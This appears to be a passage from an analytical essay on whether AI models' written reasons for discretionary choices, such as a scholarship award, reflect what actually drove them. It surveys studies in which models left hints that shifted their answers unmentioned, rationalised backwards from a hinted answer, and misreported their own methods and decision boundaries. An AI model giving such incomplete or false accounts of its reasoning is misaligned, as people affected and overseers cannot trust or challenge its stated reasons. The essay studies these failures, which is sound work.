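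When a model writes "caring for a parent shows exceptional commitment, so the award should go to Ahmed", the run looks more like drifting followed by a description of commitment than like commitment itself. A commitment in Chang's sense is an act of will, and producing a sentence that describes one is not the same thing. If the sentence comes after the name, it also comes too late to be the source of a reason for choosing Ahmed. The fact that nothing carries over to the next run doesn't rule out commitment, because Chang allows a person to abandon a commitment a moment after making it.

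This kind of reason is awkward even for human trustees. A person may decide for herself what her career is for, but Brown could fairly object if a trustee created a reason against her by an act of will on the day of the decision. The trustees would do better to commit to valuing care before they know who has applied.

### One thousand runs

The figures in this example are invented. Given the two files, the model names Ahmed with probability 0.52 and Brown with 0.48, then writes a paragraph of reasons. In 1,000 runs, it names Ahmed about 520 times and Brown about 480. It praises Ahmed's year of caring in the first group of paragraphs and Brown's marks and reading club in the second, without mentioning in any of them that the result was close.

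The trustees then delete the year of caring from Ahmed's file, leave everything else alone, and run the model another 1,000 times. It now names Ahmed about 300 times, so his probability has fallen from 0.52 to 0.30. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 30 in either direction, so the trustees can be confident that the year of caring raised Ahmed's chances by roughly 22 percentage points. (They can be much less confident that the model favours him at all, since 1,000 runs of an even contest could easily produce 520 wins.)

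How much the year of caring explains a particular award depends on the random draw. The software generates a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it names Ahmed whenever the number is below his probability. If the number is 0.10, he wins with or without the caring. If it is 0.41, he wins only because of the caring, and if it is 0.80, he loses either way. Ahmed would therefore have won about 300 of his 520 winning runs anyway, although all 520 paragraphs may cite his caring as the reason.

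If the operator saved the random number, the trustees can find out whether the year of caring made a difference. If the number was 0.41, it did, because without that year 0.41 would not have been low enough for Ahmed to win. But the year of caring doesn't explain why the number was 0.41 rather than 0.60, which would have given Brown the award on the same files. The number was a cause of the decision but not a reason for it, because nobody took it to favour Ahmed.

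If the model writes its reasoning before the name, the random draws begin with the reasoning. A draw may determine whether the first sentence is about caring or marks, and the rest of the reasoning may follow from that sentence. The stated consideration could then affect which name the model writes, but chance would have helped select that consideration.

The trustees could avoid the draw by making the software always take the most probable name. This would make the decision repeatable but no better supported. Ahmed would win all 1,000 runs, but only because of a four-point margin, which corresponds to a gap of just 0.08 between the two names' scores at a temperature of 1. Anything that lowered his probability by slightly more than two points would give every run to Brown. If putting his file second lowered it by three points, the order of the files would be as decisive as the year of caring,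 and the counterfactual test would identify both as causes.

Taking the most probable name also turns a slight lean into a policy. If the carer has a probability of 0.52 in each of 100 similar contests, drawing names at random according to their probabilities gives carers about 52 awards, whereas always taking the most probable name gives them 100. This can happen without any trustee having decided that carers should always win close contests.

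The probabilities also don't show whether the model's options are equally good or on a par. If one of two equally good options improves slightly, a person should always choose it. A model that draws at random will usually just become a little more likely to name it. The formula that turns scores into probabilities produces this gradual change whatever the options are, so the change isn't evidence of parity, though it superficially resembles the behaviour of someone whose options are on a par. A single score for each applicant can represent only more, less and equal, and Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even a range of values for each option couldn't represent parity.

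### Discretion in training

Where the trustees' instructions leave the choice open, the model's lean towards Ahmed comes largely from its training. Developers commonly show *annotators* two possible answers to the same message, ask which is better, and then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The annotators face open choices too. If a user writes that she is tired and can't concentrate, one answer might list possible illnesses, another might tell her to see a doctor, and a third might reassure her. Accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety are all reasonable principles, but they favour different answers.

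Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude to decide which answer is better or safer. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from the starting list of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on learning principles from users. For each pair of answers in two public datasets, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer, if either, followed each principle better. They then sorted the pairs into three groups. In cases of consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In cases of conflict, principles favour different answers. In cases of indifference, no principle favours either answer.

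Principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues hold that an annotator has no discretion when the principles agree, so they call a choice against that consensus arbitrary. People made such choices in 28.9% of consensus cases in HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by Claude's developer, Anthropic, and in 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases, respectively, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6% and 7.7%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but that figure means little because GPT-4o had also determined what the consensus was.

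"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the human results, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. They therefore couldn't have misread or ignored the text of the principles, which is how *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests describing such cases. Some may have been careless, and others may have acted on a good consideration that the list omits. For the same reason, indifference shows only that the listed principles didn't settle the choice, not that the annotator had no reason for it.

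Conflicts between principles are more revealing, because choosing either answer means overriding a principle. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won and used the results to give it a priority score, much like a chess rating. In HH-RLHF, human annotators gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful or obedient. No principle won every time.

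The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the principles with the human one. A discrepancy of 0% means the rankings are identical, and 100% means one is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated rankings would therefore differ by about 50% on average. On HH-RLHF, the discrepancy was 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest discrepancy of the three, at 16%. Buyl and colleagues suggest that both DeepSeek-V3 and the people who labelled that dataset leaned towards helpfulness.

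Training on human judgements did not reliably teach models the human ranking. Developers often use the judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, then use its scores to train the language model. Reward models built on Llama-3 and Mistral, two openly available language models, had discrepancies of 14% and 21% on HH-RLHF. The Llama-3 language model's discrepancy rose slightly, from 69% to 71%, after training with reward models. These are small models, and the larger ones in the study date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, they show that a developer can't assume a model will weigh principles as its annotators did.

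Developers have given reasons for leaving these matters open. Anthropic said it largely let the workers who labelled its early data use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would compensate for less checking. OpenAI selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. These reasons support letting certain people decide, but do not favour any particular answer.

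Written principles come closer to supplying such reasons. Anthropic gave Claude a list of principles, which it called a constitution, and had the model use it to criticise and compare answers. But according to the description that Buyl and colleagues consulted in January 2025, the model drew one principle at a time and saw each one many times during training. That procedure doesn't determine which principle should prevail when two conflict. If Claude later weighs caring against marks in a consistent way, Anthropic may have supplied both considerations without deciding how to rank them.

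### Whose discretion it is

McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), would say that the model had no discretion to exercise. McCann writes about Canadian public law, where discretion is both a power and a duty to use it in a certain way. An official must stay within her authority, be impartial, avoid whim and irrelevant considerations, and form her own opinion on the facts of the case. If she treats a guideline as binding, she "fetters" her discretion, meaning she fails to exercise it.

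McCann argues that an algorithm can't fulfil this duty, because following fixed instructions fetters discretion and random variation isn't the product of reasoning. The scholarship model seems to fit this argument, since its operator must either fix the outcome by taking the top name or leave it to a draw.

But if that is the whole argument, it could also show that a human trustee lacks discretion, since her brain may be some mixture of fixed processes and chance too. Nobody concludes that, so McCann needs a further difference and offers two. Officials refine their criteria as they meet new cases, while an algorithm's meanings are fixed before anyone applies. Officials can also commit themselves to a decision while feeling what is at stake for the person affected.

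The first difference is less clear for language models than for the systems McCann had in mind. A model can bring up Ahmed's year of caring even though nobody listed caring as a criterion, and it can respond when Brown points out that she looked after a brother. The second difference is harder to dismiss, because the scholarship model won't have to face Brown and loses nothing if the award was a mistake.

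McCann also asks where people's discretion goes when an agency automates. People still decide to use an algorithm, select it and design it, and the engineers who design it are often not accountable to the people it affects. Front-line staff prepare its inputs and act on its outputs. At the scholarship fund, Ahmed loses 22 points if a clerk leaves the year of caring out of the file. A technician who sets the temperature decides whether carers win about half of the close contests or all of them, perhaps without realising that the setting affects who gets a scholarship.

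A person can still exercise discretion with the help of an algorithm. In McCann's hypothetical example, an animal shelter uses one to recommend whether to approve people who want to adopt dogs. An employee makes the decision herself when she looks at what the algorithm highlighted, checks the rest of the form for evidence against the recommendation, and then follows it. McCann warns that if her employer demands more decisions than she could make without the tool, she may stop forming her own opinions and so no longer exercise discretion.

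A trustee who receives the name "Ahmed" and a confident, persuasive paragraph cannot know that nearly half of the runs would have given her "Brown" and an equally persuasive paragraph. If she saw both paragraphs and the 52–48 split, she would know that the decision is still hers to make.

She might then reasonably decide to leave it to chance. Sunstein thinks it sometimes makes sense for officials to pick. McCann holds that the duty not to act arbitrarily rules out randomness in exercising discretion, but he does not object to British Columbia's moose-hunting lottery, because legislation provides for it. The trustees could likewise announce that they will draw lots between applicants they can't separate. Their reason would be that this treats both applicants fairly. They could not defend a hidden draw this way if they then wrote a paragraph about merit, because they would be telling Brown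 that she lost on a comparison that did not decide the outcome.

### Consistency across reworded requests

The trustees might look for a reason by rewording the request 50 times without changing the facts. If the model named Ahmed every time, that would show that he didn't win because of a stray phrase in the original request, but it wouldn't show that anything about him counted in his favour.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser explain why. A shopper facing rows of identical soup cans may decide always to take the one on the left. She will do so every week, in any shop, however the shelves are labelled. As Pettigrew points out, an observer would be wrong to conclude that she prefers left-hand cans, since she adopted the habit because she was indifferent. She has a reason to have some habit, because it saves time, but no reason to prefer the can on the left.

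A model might similarly favour whichever file comes first, or names near the beginning of the alphabet. Swapping the files and changing the names would reveal those tendencies, but a tendency to favour carers would remain after both changes. To find out whether it is more than a habit, the trustees can adapt the bank's test of adding a guarantor to an applicant's file. They might add to Ahmed's file that the fund has already given him a separate award for his year of caring, or that his marks didn't suffer during it, and see whether the model's preference for him weakens. If it doesn't, the model is responding to the mention of caring much as the shopper responds to the left-hand side of the shelf.

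Inconsistency is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two conscientious trustees could read the same files and disagree, and if Chang is right about parity, one trustee could choose Ahmed this year and someone like Brown the next without being irrational either time. She might have had a reason for each choice and acted on it. The good paragraph accompanying each of the model's 480 awards to Brown isn't enough to support the same conclusion about the model, since the files and the request were identical in every run and only the random numbers differed.

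## Testing whether a model's stated reason affected its choice

The trustees tested one of the model's reasons for choosing Ahmed by deleting the year of caring from his file. Reasons for turning someone down are often easier to test, because they are usually about something the person lacks. If the model writes that Brown lost because her file has no teacher's reference, the trustees can add one and ask again. If the model still chooses Ahmed, they have some evidence that the missing reference made no difference.

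### Supplying the missing fact

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this kind of test on small language models that anyone can download. Each model read a quiz question and short profiles of several candidates, such as people or films, and picked one as the answer. It then had to name a candidate it had ruled out and state what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence containing the missing fact to the profile and asked the original question again in a new conversation, without the earlier answers.

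One question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B was given profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. It wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence from another film's profile, about a director who died in 2010, and changed its subject to *The Hole in the Wall*. The new sentence was false, but it supplied the information the model had said was missing.

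Adding any sentence to a profile might make the model more likely to choose that profile, whatever the sentence's content. To check for this, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football, and added both sentences to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned.

| Sentence added | Profile that received it | Film the model then chose |
|---|---|---|
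| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Only adding the date of death to the profile that the model had complained about changed the model's choice. The date therefore affected the decision in this case, but it didn't justify it. The new choice was still a bad one, because the question was about two films and *The Hole in the Wall* is neither of them.

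Because one film is weak evidence, Rastogi repeated the procedure on hundreds of questions. The clearest result comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets), each choosing among four candidates. In 25 of about 380 cases, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate but adding the irrelevant sentence did not. In 7 cases, only the irrelevant sentence did so. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, where 1 would mean that the two sentences worked equally well. With so few informative cases, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.54 and 8.26. The missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but the difference was only about 5% of all cases, which is small for something the model had just given as its reason for rejection.

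The other comparisons are less favourable. Rastogi made twelve and corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when making many comparisons. The result above remained significant after correction (p = 0.021), but the comparison that Rastogi designed the study to make was not significant (p = 0.2428). It concerned a candidate that the model had never mentioned. If a model rules candidates out for lacking a date of death, it should respond when any such candidate is given one. Adding the missing fact had more effect than adding the irrelevant sentence there too, by 17 cases to 6. When the same models chose among six candidates, as in the film example, the effect at the unmentioned candidate was significant after correction, though only because of one model, Mistral, and the effect at the named candidate was not. Neither effect was convincing in three further models.

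The strongest result was unrelated to the content of the reason. With six candidates, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the named candidate's profile than when he added it to the unmentioned one's, by 36 cases to 9. The named candidate was probably the model's runner-up, and a small disturbance may be enough to move it into first place. The film example slightly supports this explanation. When the model had to answer with a single letter, its probability of giving *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 5.5% to 7.9% with the date of death and to 8.9% with the football.

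About 32% of the complaints that said a specific fact was missing were wrong, because the profile already contained it. Such a complaint can't justify a rejection. If the model misread the profile, the complaint might still describe an operative reason, like the false conviction that led an official to refuse a licence. The model might also have produced a typical complaint regardless of what the profile contained. Rastogi could not distinguish these two possibilities by supplying the fact, since it was already there.

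These findings come from one independent researcher, who tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial products. The sentences containing the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and the main effect was weaker in the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness. Most of the complaints appeared only because Rastogi asked for them. In a pilot, models complained unprompted in 21% of cases, and in 73% when the prompt requested a complaint. Quiz questions also have right answers, unlike the choice between Ahmed and Brown. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

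### Influences that explanations leave out

Earlier experiments worked in the opposite direction. Researchers planted an influence in the prompt, confirmed that it changed the model's answer, and then checked whether the explanation mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or arranged the worked examples so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention these influences.

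In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six types of hint to test *reasoning models*, which generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then gave the same types of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's developer and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

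How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The 12 models Young tested had an acknowledgement rate of only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a bare answer without mentioning it but were more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation, perhaps because they had to work through it. Small differences in these rates don't mean much, because the rates depend on who or what judges whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Young used three methods to judge the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

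Young found a larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Someone in Brown's position would normally see only the answer, so the letter she receives could omit an influence that was recorded in the reasoning.

These experiments show that explanations are often incomplete, not that they are false. Suppose the chair of the scholarship fund adds a note to Ahmed's file saying that she hopes he wins, and his probability rises from 0.52 to 0.80. The model's paragraph mentions only the year of caring. The caring may still have added as much as it did before, in which case the paragraph gives one consideration that affected the outcome and omits another. Brown could fairly complain that the stated reason was incomplete, since the omitted influence is the one she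 would most want to challenge.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and then let the models answer. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. So asking the scholarship model to reason before it names anyone doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will affect whom it names.

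Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit exactly, which together gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic by itself.

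Here the model clearly misdescribes its own method, but this is weaker evidence about reasons. Carrying the 1 shows that 95 is correct, however the model reached it, just as a loan officer can justify a refusal without knowing how her neurons produced it. Someone who asks why Ahmed won wants to know which facts about him counted, not which internal paths compared him with Brown. A model could be right about those facts while being wrong about the paths.

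In a more troubling example from the same research, the researchers gave the model a hard mathematical problem with a hint about the answer. In some cases they could see it working backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that led there. The steps came before the answer in the text, but the hinted answer had determined them. A post hoc rationalisation can therefore appear in the text before the decision, as the Legal Realists suspected of judicial opinions. Few people could check for this in practice, because in 2025 the method took hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words and captured only a fraction of what the model computed.

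### Predicting a model's other choices

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend models' explanations. They argue that experiments with hints become less informative as models improve, because better models stop falling for the hints. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits it had no workable test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

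In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then sees another patient who differs in at most two respects, and guesses what the original model will decide. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *a* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *b* its accuracy with it, the score is

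(b − a) / (1 − a)

which is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 mistakes per hundred guesses, and the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs of cases, covering health, business and ethics. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are closer to today's models than any that Rastogi tested, although their developers have since released newer ones. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%.

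However, an explanation can improve predictions without identifying what affected the decision, as the example of race and reoffending showed. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about using language models to explain human choices. An evaluation has to rule out the possibility that the explanation came from a "narrator" that sees only the choice and invents a plausible account of it. If a narrator would have scored just as well, the score is not evidence that the explanation identifies what affected the decision.

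Mayne and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using five families of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The substitute explanations scored lower for all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer draws on something that models from other families lack. But the substitutes did almost as well. For Alibaba's Qwen models, their own explanations scored 34.2% and the substitutes scored 31.2%, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from what any capable model could have written about the case.

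Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let four men die, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The principle would have required it to do nothing in both cases, so the sex of the people at risk must have affected its choice, though the explanation didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

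The dilemma resembles a discretionary decision more closely than the medical cases do, because it has no agreed answer and a respectable principle supports each option. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. The results therefore support trusting a model's explanation of why it expects a patient to have diabetes much more than its explanation of why it favors Ahmed over Brown.

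When the models estimated people's incomes, differences in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than differences in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues did not find that models were generally hiding their biases. They think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. Some of the shortfall in the models' scores also comes from randomness, since no explanation can predict a random draw. For one Qwen model, even a perfect predictor could have scored only 78%, but the actual score was 36%.

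### Reporting weights and thresholds

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, provide the best evidence that models can describe what drives their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as its floor area and the height of its ceilings. The researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and calculated

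score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each *x* is how much of an attribute the option has and each *w* is its weight. The character always chose the option with the higher score. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate how heavily each attribute counted, and asked the models in separate conversations to report the weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Common sense could not have produced this result, since before this training the models did little better than chance when they guessed the same weights.

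With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are far from reliable. But Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples. Accuracy also improved for preferences that the researchers had never trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best published figure for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

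Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as preferring them, without introspection. This matters less for whether a stated reason affected a choice, because a correct report is useful however the model arrives at it. A more serious limitation is that the reports describe how much weight a model generally gives each factor. A trustee could learn from such a report that caring usually counts for more than marks, but not whether caring decided this year's award.

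For that she needs to know how close the decision was and what would have reversed it. Models have done much worse at this. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models to make predictions, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that its prediction would be reversed, and checked what it predicted for the changed version in a new conversation.

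On the income task, 97% of the changes reversed the prediction, but many were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a house that it thought was worth less than $1.5 million into one worth more, it often chose the largest house available. In 46% of such cases, it proposed 10,000 square feet with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. An owner would learn almost nothing from this about why the model valued the original house below $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small, and only 36% of their changes on the income task reversed the prediction. Unstable predictions don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of the changes that had originally failed also failed with every new wording.

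The models in this study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust a common kind of explanation, in which a model says what would have changed its decision. If the bank's agent tells Lucie she would have got her loan with another £2,000 a year, the bank should check by rerunning her file with that income before it sends the letter.

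### Requests for reasons that change the choice

A trustee who asks an AI system for a name and a paragraph explaining the choice might get a different name from one who asks only for a name. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, one of which might be a 70% chance of $100. The prompt asked for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a short mathematical justification. The paper compared the models' choices with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

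Asking for an explanation considerably changed the choices of ordinary conversational models. Asking for one sentence usually brought their choices closer to the ideal chooser's, while asking for mathematics often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, however, became less like the ideal chooser's with either kind of explanation. Models specially trained in mathematical reasoning changed their choices less, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed theirs.

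Ge and colleagues did not separate prompts that led a model to explain first from those that led it to choose first. The *request* for an explanation could affect the choice in either case, because it is in the text from the beginning and can influence every word that follows.

The result complicates Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' view that giving reasons improves decisions mainly by putting pressure on a human decider. Asking a model for reasons can change its decision without any such pressure, but the change isn't reliably for the better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites several studies in which asking for explanations made models less accurate.

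The request also has to stay the same during a counterfactual test. If the trustees asked for a paragraph when Ahmed's file mentioned caring and for only a name after they deleted the mention, they could not tell whether the deletion or the new request had changed his probability. They could not rely on one run with each version either, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single outputs as definitive.

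### What a difference leaves open

Even if the trustees test properly and find that the cited fact affected the model's choice, the model may not have treated that fact as a point in the candidate's favour. In the film example, the question was about directors' deaths, and the new sentence may have affected the model's choice simply because it also mentioned a director's death. A person who took the date to support her answer would care which date it was. A death in 2010 supports an answer to "who died later?" only if the other director died before 2010, and a death in 1925 would probably have counted against it.

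Rastogi looked for this difference but had too little data. The inserted date made the edited candidate the right answer in 6 of the 24 cases where this could be determined, and left the candidate wrong in the other 18. The models switched to the candidate once in each group.

The trustees could improve this test by shortening the period of caring in Ahmed's file from a year to six months, a month and a weekend, and checking whether his advantage shrinks. If caring for a parent shows commitment, a year of it shows more than a weekend. If a weekend helps him as much as a year, the model is reacting to the mention of caring rather than to its length, and its paragraph about exceptional commitment gives the wrong reason for favoring him.

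Even an advantage that shrinks in the right way would not satisfy Graff, who requires a perspective from which the fact counts in favour of the choice. Plunkett and colleagues' models illustrate his concern. If the random weights assigned to Macbeth favoured low ceilings, the trained models preferred flats with low ceilings for him, and could often report roughly how much the ceilings mattered. But the only accurate explanation of why low ceilings were better would be that a random number had come out negative. It is hard to find anything that a low ceiling was good for, even though it affected the choice and the model reported its effect correctly.

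### Two sufficient reasons

A stated reason can also fail a counterfactual test even though it mattered. Someone who turns down a job because of low pay and a three-hour commute might have turned it down for either reason alone. If the employer doubles the pay and she still refuses, the low pay may still have contributed to her original refusal.

Suppose a third applicant, Clark, already holds another scholarship and has only one term of study left. The fund's rules permit an award to her, but the model recommends against it and cites the other scholarship. The trustees delete each fact separately, then both together. The following results are invented.

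| Other scholarship in file? | One term left? | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.97% |
| No | Yes | 95% |
| Yes | No | 95% |
| No | No | 12% |

If the trustees delete only the other scholarship, the probability of refusal falls by about five points. If the software always takes the most probable answer, as Rastogi's did, it still refuses Clark every time, and the scholarship seems to have made no difference. But when she has more than a term left, the scholarship raises the probability of refusal from 12% to 95%. Deleting only the scholarship hid this effect because having a term or less left was enough on its own to get her refused.

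This may be one reason Rastogi found such small effects. Each model had to name one thing that a rejected candidate lacked, but a candidate can have several faults. A model might have been looking for both a date of death and a better-matching title, so supplying the date would have fixed only one fault. Mayne and colleagues likewise criticise tests that vary one concept at a time, because such tests don't capture how considerations combine. Their own comparisons allowed two features to differ at once.

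Changing both facts can't settle every case. The table would look the same if the other scholarship had been the model's only ground for refusal and the remaining term of study had affected its decision only after the trustees deleted the scholarship. To tell whether the remaining term contributed to the original refusal, the trustees would need evidence about the model's process, and tracing a model's calculations is much harder for a whole application file than for a sum.

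They would also have to decide which facts to combine. A file with ten relevant facts has 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each combination 1,000 times would take more than a million runs per applicant.

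## Human judges and an AI model deciding the same appeal

Researchers can run counterfactual tests on people too, but a person who has already decided a case can't decide it afresh. Researchers therefore give different versions of a file to different people and compare the groups' decisions. This shows whether a fact affected decisions on average, but not whether it affected any particular person's decision. Legal scholars have tried this with judges and found that their written reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced their decisions.

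### Thirty-two judges and a war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with a few details changed. The judges read invented briefs on a single, easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether the trial court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier ruling, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the file.

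The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors the researchers surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons concentrated on the precedent and on other legal and policy considerations, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

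The sample was small, with about 16 judges for each defendant, so a gap of 45 percentage points amounts to about seven decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 14 of 16 judges upheld the decision against one defendant and 7 of 16 upheld it against the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 70 points. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of precedent, especially since the researchers had chosen a weak precedent.

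The judges may have been honest, since none of them could compare the two defendants. A judge who sympathized with the defendant may have found his lawyers' arguments more convincing and then sincerely written down the ones that convinced her. In that case her operative reason was a legal argument, and sympathy was merely a cause of the weight she gave it. Or she may have decided out of sympathy and then looked for law to support her decision, as the Legal Realists suspected. We can't tell from the experiment which happened, and a prosecutor who lost the appeal couldn't tell from her opinion alone.

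### GPT-4o and the same file

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. The model's result matches that of Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), which gave the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools and found that their decisions followed the law rather than sympathy.

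GPT-4o's opinions also gave a more accurate account than the judges' opinions of how these two influences affected the decisions. Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that even when the model acknowledged sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Changing those facts made no difference to its decisions.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o could have produced an accurate account without any access to its own workings. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture. Models learn law from what he calls the official story, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from whatever else moved the judges who wrote them. A model that has learned both to decide cases and to write opinions this way will tend to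 give reasons that match its decisions. Posner still doubts that a model's reasons are its motivations. The experiment varied only two facts, so it can't show whether other things, such as the order of the briefs or a turn of phrase, also affected GPT-4o without appearing in its opinions.

The researchers tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither worked. The model's complete disregard for sympathy did not come from these instructions, which bears on whose reason "follow the precedent" was. Posner and Saran later suggested two sources, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French news report. One is the training text, including textbooks that describe an idealised rule of law. The other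 is a set of limits that developers impose, which seem to include a commitment to the rule of law. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI had partly settled how a judge should treat mercy, and a court that used the model would have adopted OpenAI's view, perhaps without knowing it.

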